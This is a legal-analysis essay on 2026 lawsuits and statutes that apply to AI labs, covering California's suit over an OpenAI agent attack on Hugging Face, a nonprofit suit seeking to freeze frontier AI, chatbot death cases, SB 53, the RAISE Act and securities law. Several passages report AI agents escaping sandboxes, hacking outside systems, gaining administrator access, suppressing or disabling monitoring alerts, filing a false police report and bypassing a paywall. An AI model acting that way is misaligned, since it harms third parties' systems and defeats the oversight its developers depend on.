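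- In the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the sandbox and were misusing other organizations' computers.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.
- Agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

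Boone adds that in early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

These incidents differ in how well they show that the assurances were misleading. An assurance from 2025 was accurate if the monitoring worked then, even if agents found a way around it in 2026. The October discovery is therefore weak evidence unless the flaw had existed for some time. The missed signs before July are stronger evidence because they suggest that the monitoring was already failing. The state's strongest evidence is that Hugging Face noticed the attack first, because a company that claims constant oversight of its experiments should not have to learn from the victim that hundreds of agents are attacking it.

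In his announcement, Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The figure came from OpenAI itself, so the company would struggle to dispute it or to keep it out as hearsay. But a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to a coordinated attack, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the full set. Without those details, the figure shows that the problem recurred but not how serious it usually was.

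OpenAI could argue that "robust" and "secure" are puffery. Those words are hard to measure, so Bonta would do better to rely on specific commitments. For example, OpenAI's policy required continuous monitoring, and whether the company did it is a factual question that should be answerable from its logs.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on its assurances.

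Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would come to $400,000. That is trivial for a company valued in Florida's complaint at more than $850 billion. The total would be far higher if the judge counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, which could cost it much more.

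The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a polluted river, and the state can ask a court to end it. Bonta, the California Attorney General, argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he objects that the public has to bear the cost of protecting itself from these experiments.

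OpenAI's statements could still matter to this claim as evidence of foresight. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and years of its own warnings about AI cyberattacks support him. OpenAI's best answer may be that it has addressed each of the past incidents, so they are not a continuing condition, though that would be less convincing if its agents escaped again.

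In response to the suit, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. It has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said Bonta was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. (Four days before California sued, nonprofit groups had brought a suit against OpenAI and four of its rivals under the same law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).)

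The argument that every lab has this problem helps OpenAI more against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim. If no one yet knows how to contain such models reliably, a judge may be reluctant to treat OpenAI's failure as unreasonable. Bonta can respond that a company that cannot contain a model should not test it this way. But if the whole industry knew that agents could escape, OpenAI had less excuse for telling the public that its sandboxes were secure.

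The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The dispute matters because OpenAI holds the logs needed to check whether the assurances were true.

### Harm to users and behavior in testing

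Florida's lawsuit concerns a released product and the people who used it, and Uthmeier argues that the product's safeguards are inadequate. California's lawsuit concerns models that OpenAI had not released, and the victims it describes are organizations whose computers the agents entered. Bonta acknowledges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases, but objects that it leaves them out of its experiments.

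The difference affects what each state has to prove. For most of his claims for damages, Uthmeier must connect OpenAI's conduct to particular deaths and injuries, and OpenAI can argue that a user's illness or a gunman's decision was the real cause. Bonta has less trouble with causation, because OpenAI acknowledges that its own agents carried out the attack. It is harder for him to show that assurances about research most people never see were likely to mislead the public. He can argue that these assurances matter more because outsiders have no other way to judge whether the experiments are safe.

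The states also chose different speakers. Florida relies heavily on Altman, whose remarks are vivid but mostly too broad, too old or about a different danger. California relies on the company's descriptions of its own safeguards, which are less vivid but easier to compare with what happened. In 2023, when asked why people should be nervous about AI, Altman mentioned "an A.I. that could hack into computer systems." Florida cites this remark, but it would fit California's case better, because it has little to do with a suicidal teenager and OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face three years later.

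## Lawsuits that use AI executives' own warnings

Plaintiffs suing Tesla mostly quoted executives' boasts. AI executives boast too, but for years they have also warned the public that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Some plaintiffs now quote those warnings as proof that the companies know how dangerous their work is. In November 2026, four nonprofits did this in a suit asking a California judge to stop five companies from building more capable AI. Families who blame a chatbot for a death also quote executives, though remarks about safety testing and release dates help them more than warnings about extinction.

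### What a warning can prove

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen. If its chief executive has described that harm in an interview, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The interview is also evidence of what the company actually knew.

A warning is stronger evidence the more closely it matches the harm. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, but that statement shows only that the company foresaw this kind of misuse, not that it knew this user was dangerous.

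A warning that includes a probability is less useful to a plaintiff than it first appears. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at 25%. If L is the death of everyone on earth, almost any precaution seems worth its cost. But the case for a particular precaution depends on how much it would reduce P, and Amodei's figure is about AI as a whole. A judge could not use it to work out how much safer the world would be if Anthropic delayed its next model, especially if a less careful rival would then take the lead.

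Warnings can also help the company. The hearsay rule does not stop it from offering its own past warning to show that people received it, and a user who understood a danger and accepted it has a weaker claim. A warning can also be evidence that the company took care. In *Banner*, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages partly because Tesla had repeatedly told drivers to stay alert.

But Tesla gave those warnings to the drivers themselves and told them what to do, unlike an executive who talks about extinction in an interview. If the executive's company did nothing about the danger, the warning is also poor evidence of care and may be evidence of indifference.

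### The nonprofits' suit

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. The nonprofits did not sue any executives. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. In March, his firm sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman who said ChatGPT had caused her severe delusions, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

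The new suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general also used against OpenAI four days later. But his case is partly about deception, whereas the nonprofits argue that developing and releasing this technology is itself unlawful and unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to:

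- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones
- developing AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits say these practices create a public nuisance. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

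The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the suit. The other would bar them from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

The nonprofits can treat the executives' warnings as true because they do not claim that anyone deceived them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies summarize the warnings and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

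| Defendant | Warning the nonprofits quote | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | He wrote this before OpenAI existed |
| Anthropic | Amodei, 2025: a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Covers the whole industry and names no particular harm |
| Anthropic | Share filing, 2026: all insurers combined may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Describes the size of a loss, not its likelihood |
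| Google | DeepMind paper, 2025: human-level AI could "permanently destroy humanity" | About future systems |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: superhuman AI raises concerns about misuse and human control | Can also be read as a sign of care |
| SpaceX | Musk, 2014 and 2023: AI is like "summoning the demon" and could destroy civilization | He said this before SpaceX owned an AI lab |

A company's statement counts as an opposing party's statement only against that company, so the nonprofits cannot use Amodei's estimate this way to prove that Meta's models pose a danger.

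Another problem is that Altman made his 2015 remarks before he and his co-founders started OpenAI that December, so he could not have been speaking for the company. The nonprofits may still be able to use the remarks as evidence of what he believed before he ran OpenAI. Florida avoids this problem because it sued Altman himself.

Anthropic's share filing is much easier to use as evidence because the company itself submitted it to the SEC, two days before the nonprofits sued. But a company selling shares must disclose serious risks to investors, and its lawyers have good reason to include unlikely ones. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic considered a catastrophe possible, but it is weaker evidence of how likely the company thought one was.

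Besides quoting executives, the nonprofits cite the attack on Hugging Face and several smaller incidents. They allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. They also allege that Anthropic's AI sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

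These incidents are better evidence than the warnings for the claim that some systems already act outside their developers' control. But the incidents are far less serious than extinction, and the nonprofits will need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, adds that the complaint tends to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Nobody can predict everything an aircraft or a drug will do, but regulators allow both if the makers manage the risks well enough.

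In California, a judge decides Unfair Competition Law claims without a jury, so executives' talk of demons and the end of the world is less likely to prejudice the decision. But the judge will also expect evidence beyond vivid quotations.

### Standing and causation

Before a court considers whether AI is dangerous, the nonprofits must show standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles them to sue. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published two months before the suit, lawyers doubted that executives' warnings would let people sue to prevent a disaster.

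In an earlier suit, Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, sought to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. He argued that his expertise gave him a personal stake. In September 2025, a federal judge dismissed his claims because he had not shown a concrete injury of his own, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). She let him amend most of them. He tried again, and OpenAI replied that possible future harms were not an injury, according to Mealey's' *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

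The nonprofits have a better chance because they sued in a state court, where the federal standing rules that defeated Hunt do not apply. California's Unfair Competition Law instead requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

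The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to respond to the dangers of AI. They will have to show what that work was, and that they did not divert the resources just to prepare a lawsuit. The companies can reply that these groups campaign about technology anyway. Each company can also argue that the groups would have spent the same money even if it had never built a model, because the other four would still have built theirs.

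Causation is harder to establish for the catastrophe itself. A court can act before a harm occurs, but it usually wants evidence that the harm is likely and that the defendant's conduct would contribute to it. In Hunt's case, OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The break-ins weaken that argument because they are concrete and have already happened. But a judge could find that they justify better containment of AI agents without finding that they justify a halt to AI development.

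### Free speech and the power to order a halt

The companies may argue that the suit punishes executives for speaking about a matter of public concern. Some of the speech has strong constitutional protection, such as Amodei's 2023 warning to US senators about the danger of a biological attack. But the US Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not stop a party from using someone's words as evidence of motive or intent. California also lets defendants get weak suits over protected speech dismissed early, but its Supreme Court has limited this to suits in which the speech is the alleged wrong, rather than just evidence of it, and the nonprofits object to what the companies build.

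A better free-speech argument is that the order itself would restrict speech, because AI models produce text and their code is a form of expression. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

The greatest obstacle is probably the order the nonprofits want. The Unfair Competition Law gives judges broad power to stop unlawful practices, but California's appeals courts have told them to hold back when an order would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. Deciding whether five leading AI companies may improve their products fits that description well.

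The nonprofits can answer that no regulator is doing the job. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears losing ground to China, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or penalties. A judge might see the lack of binding rules as a gap for the court to fill, or as a choice by elected officials that the court should respect.

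The order would also be hard to enforce. A new model may be better at programming but no better at biology, so the judge would have to decide what "more capable" means and who measures it. The ban on autonomous AI research is narrower and fits the warnings about self-improvement more closely, but the judge would still have to decide how much human direction takes research outside the ban.

After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The nonprofits could cite this as proof that a pause is practical, while OpenAI could argue that it shows the company takes care and doesn't need a court order. However, OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time.

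If the nonprofits get past the early motions, a judge could order something less drastic, such as independent tests of the sandboxes that are supposed to contain AI agents. The evidence about past escapes would matter more for such an order than Altman's or Amodei's predictions.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Families who sue over a death can easily show an injury. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose suicide Florida also cites, sued OpenAI and Altman personally. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on suicide methods and offered to help write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

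The Raines use Altman's conduct and words mainly to argue that OpenAI chose speed over safety. They allege, as Florida later did, that he rushed the release of GPT-4o and cut short its safety testing. They also quote his TED remark about learning from releases while the stakes are low as evidence that OpenAI knowingly exposed the public to problems the company had not solved. OpenAI can respond that no amount of testing finds every fault, and that gradual release is a sensible way to find the rest. Records of what the company's testers found before the launch would help a jury choose between these readings.

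Altman also wrote about vulnerable users in October 2025, six months after Raine died. He said on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and would now relax some of the limits. Because he wrote the post after the death, it cannot show what he knew beforehand, but it may show that tighter limits were possible. California bars evidence of later safety measures as proof of negligence, but its Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in claims that a product was defective. The post could therefore be admissible on the family's product defect claim but not on its negligence claim.

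OpenAI's defense relies partly on its own warnings. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI said that Raine had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the company tells users not to rely on the chatbot's answers without checking them. The advice about checking answers is a weak defense because it concerns factual mistakes rather than the effect of long conversations on someone in distress. The urging to seek help is more relevant, but the family can argue that it did little good if the chatbot kept discussing suicide.

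More families have sued since then, including the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin in November 2025. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described a suit alleging that OpenAI had "actual and constructive knowledge" that ChatGPT's humanlike manner led people to use it in place of human support. A company has constructive knowledge of something it should have known. An executive's public comment about users becoming attached to chatbots could help prove either kind of knowledge if it came before the harm. McGuireWoods called the legal theories in these suits untested. Judges do not yet appear to have ruled on whether Altman is personally liable for a user's death or whether a jury may hear his remarks.

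The case that produced the Florida ruling on speech came closest to testing an executive's liability. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Her lawyers describe it in Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. The judge let most of the claims proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the founders were responsible.

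### Whether the suits will discourage warnings

If plaintiffs can use an executive's warnings against his company, its lawyers will probably advise him to stop giving them. Tesla made a similar argument about "visionary projections," but the concern is more serious for warnings. Executives have a reason to keep boasting even at some legal risk, because boasts help sell the product. Candid warnings mostly benefit other people, such as officials deciding whether to regulate and researchers deciding what to study. If the warnings stopped, those people would lose information that few outsiders could replace.

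One reply is that plaintiffs can prove what a company knew from its internal documents, so an executive gains little by staying silent in public. The tobacco industry is the best-known example, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compares the suits against chatbot makers to the campaign against it. Tobacco executives did not warn the public, and in 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Their companies' files showed otherwise, and in 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on such files in finding that the industry had deceived smokers for decades.

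This reply is only partly convincing. Plaintiffs usually get internal documents only after a judge has refused to dismiss their case, and until then public statements may be the best evidence they have. Executives who fear lawsuits may also stop putting their concerns in writing, or send them through lawyers to keep them confidential, as tobacco companies did with some of their research. Either would be worse than public silence, because a company's own engineers need to know about the dangers.

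The second reply is that silence also creates liability. A company that knows of a danger and does not tell its customers can be sued for failure to warn, and a jury is likely to judge it more harshly if it hid the danger. Kentucky is suing Character.AI partly because the company did not disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Investors could similarly sue Anthropic if it left a serious known risk out of its share filing.

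These duties give a company reason to tell customers and investors about specific dangers of its products, but nobody has a legal duty to tell an interviewer the odds of human extinction. Legislators can require more disclosure, although companies may resist. xAI, for example, has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

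Medicine has some data on whether protecting candor from lawsuits works. Most US states have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology, or at least an expression of sympathy, out of a malpractice trial. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws generally did not reduce the number of claims. For doctors who do not perform surgery, the laws made a lawsuit more likely, perhaps because apologies alerted patients to mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

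After the University of Michigan's health system began disclosing errors to patients and offering them compensation, its monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010). The study had no control group, and malpractice claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Still, candor seems safer for a hospital that also fixes the problem than for one that only apologizes. An AI company might likewise be safer warning of a risk if it can show what it did to address that risk, though warning the public before any harm occurs is quite different from apologizing to one injured patient.

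There is little sign so far that AI companies have stopped warning about AI's dangers. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of others signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks. Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits in the November suit, criticized the letter in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, accusing the industry of fighting the safeguards that would help. But a joint letter is a safe way to warn, because no single executive has to defend it. A better test would be whether executives become less willing to discuss their own products' dangers in interviews, but nobody seems to have measured that.

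Courts could reduce the chilling effect without excluding all warnings. A judge can give little weight to a general prediction about AI and more to a specific warning about the danger that later hurt someone. The judge can also treat prompt action on a warning as evidence of care. Executives would then have less reason to avoid discussing extinction, but a company would still have to explain why it released a product after its executive had described the harm the product later caused.

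## How the rules would apply to AI labs' claims about model behavior

Besides boasting and warning about their technology, AI companies make claims about how their models behave, such as that a model is honest or follows instructions. Judges have said little about such claims so far, but several laws could apply to them. These include new laws in California, New York and the European Union, as well as the US Securities Act of 1933, which covers what a company tells investors when it first sells shares to the public.

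### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers, and they must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

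No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it is following its framework. The law does not limit either ban to formal documents, so a chief executive's remark in an interview could probably count as a statement by the company.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The risk must be foreseeable, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

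- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself is therefore outside the definition, however misleading the company's claims about its safety may be.

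SB 53 exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." The statement must meet both conditions. A chief executive who sincerely says his model cannot help anyone build a weapon, without first asking the staff who tested it, has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. Lawmakers added this exemption while the bill was pending and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

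Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for them, and only large developers are liable. A private plaintiff might try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice, but a court would have to decide whether SB 53 allows such a suit.

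SB 53 also makes it easier for the state to learn that a statement was false, because it protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. An engineer who hears the chief executive misdescribe a test result can report it before any lawsuit brings out the company's records.

### The first accusations under SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times. In February 2026, it said the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety policy required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high." At that level, the policy called for special protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

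OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex could not, based on proxy tests and its own experts' opinions, but that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the policy did not look ambiguous to him.

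OpenAI's answer is a better defense against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its own rules. It had explained its reading of the policy in the safety report it released with the model, which is some evidence of good faith. But SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a large developer that does not follow its framework can owe a penalty even if it misread the framework in good faith.

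In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI had said in a new framework, published in May, that it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released preview and final versions of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control.

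OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It may have assigned the tiers privately, but the law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. Anyone can check whether that summary exists, which makes this accusation much easier to test than one about how a model behaves. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for them.

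In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was monitoring whether the AI industry was complying with state law, and Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quoted him as saying that it was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. But his November suit over the Hugging Face attack does not appear to use SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and a summary by Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, lists no SB 53 claim.

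Bonta may have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because it has no good-faith exemption and covers more than catastrophic risk. SB 53 adds to companies' other duties instead of replacing them, so he could still bring a separate case under it. Other states have also relied on general consumer law. Vinyas notes that Florida, Texas and a group of eight states have sued OpenAI, and that most of these suits accuse it of hiding incidents from ChatGPT users.

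Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company originally opposed.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, so its requirements may become more specific than those of California's law.

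New York's rule on false statements is close to California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the duties of all frontier developers.

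Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. A chief executive who keeps repeating a false claim about catastrophic risk could therefore cost the company more in New York than in California.

Federal law has not displaced either act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

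Members of both parties in Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

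By mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. Depending on its wording, a federal law aimed at state AI rules might remove the bans in SB 53 and the RAISE Act without affecting ordinary fraud and consumer protection law.

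### False statements in a share offering

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, which tells investors about the business and its risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled.

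These investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. The US Supreme Court described the company's liability in 1983 as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements," because the company writes the registration statement, controls the facts in it and receives the investors' money, while buyers have little else to go on. The chief executive, who must sign the statement, is also personally liable unless he can show that he investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe it was accurate. Investors usually do not have to prove that they read it.

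Damages depend on the share price. If an investor paid $50 a share in the offering and sold at $30, the investor can claim up to $20 a share. If the company proves that $15 of the fall was not caused by the false statement, it owes $5 a share.

The safe harbor for forecasts that helped Tesla in *Lamontagne* does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A company new to the market has no public record of forecasts for investors to compare with its results, and it has a strong reason to sound optimistic. The safe harbor also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and private AI labs generally don't file them. Judges can still dismiss a claim over a forecast if the prospectus warned specifically about what went wrong.

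In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. If a lab writes "we believe our model is honest" in such a statement, a reasonable investor will assume that somebody tested the model, so the sentence could be misleading if nobody did or if the tests went badly.

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it filed publicly in October. Liability under Section 11 depends on what the registration statement contains when it takes effect, so a company can correct a draft before then. Anthropic warned in the filing that all insurers combined may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so a buyer would have difficulty claiming that the company had hidden the possibility of one.

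The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that talk of existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas warnings in a prospectus are legal representations. That is mostly right, but a company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one, because investors rarely lose money when a danger turns out to be smaller than the company said.

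A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. The Ninth Circuit has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over such warnings. Anthropic has said in a risk report that its models have taken misaligned actions, meaning actions their developers did not intend, to complete difficult tasks, according to a news item on the investing site Webull. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." A prospectus that said only that its models "could" misbehave, or that repeated the older estimate, would therefore risk misleading investors.

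An executive's interview is not normally part of the registration statement, so Section 11 does not cover it. But a company can include one. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the text to its registration statement. Section 12 separately covers prospectuses and oral statements that a seller uses to sell shares in a public offering. The seller can escape liability under Section 12 by proving that he did not know the statement was false and could not have found out with reasonable care.

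### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to write the directive's rules into national law. The previous directive, from 1985, did not make clear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

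A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court must consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Lawyers generally understand "presentation" to include advertising. A chief executive's claims at a product launch would probably count as presentation, but it is less certain that a passing remark on a podcast would.

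The directive, like the consumer expectations test in *Benavides*, does not require the injured person to have heard the claim. But it covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A subscriber who feels cheated, or an investor whose shares have fallen, would have to rely on another law.

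The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This could matter a great deal in a case about a large AI model, because developers often cannot explain why their model gave a particular answer.

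### Three statements by a chief executive

Suppose the chief executive of a large AI lab makes three statements while the company is preparing its IPO: "Our model does not deceive users," "Next year it will do a scientist's job," and "This technology could cause a catastrophe." Suppose also that the prospectus repeats them word for word.

| Statement | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Section 11 | EU directive |
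|---|---|---|---|
| Does not deceive users | Usually outside the rules on catastrophic risk | Very risky, because it is an unqualified factual claim | Raises the level of safety people can expect |
| Will do a scientist's job | Outside, but may contradict a low risk rating | No safe harbor, but an honest forecast is not false just because it fails | Reveals little about the current product |
| Could cause a catastrophe | About the right subject, but hard to prove false | Protects the company unless it hides a known problem | Does not excuse a defect |

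Most deception by a chatbot, such as telling a user that it has checked a source when it has not, could not kill dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 probably does not apply to the claim about deception. It might apply if the executive was answering a question about whether the model could trick its developers and escape their control. A claim that the lab had tested for deception "as our framework requires" would also fall under the ban on misleading statements about compliance.

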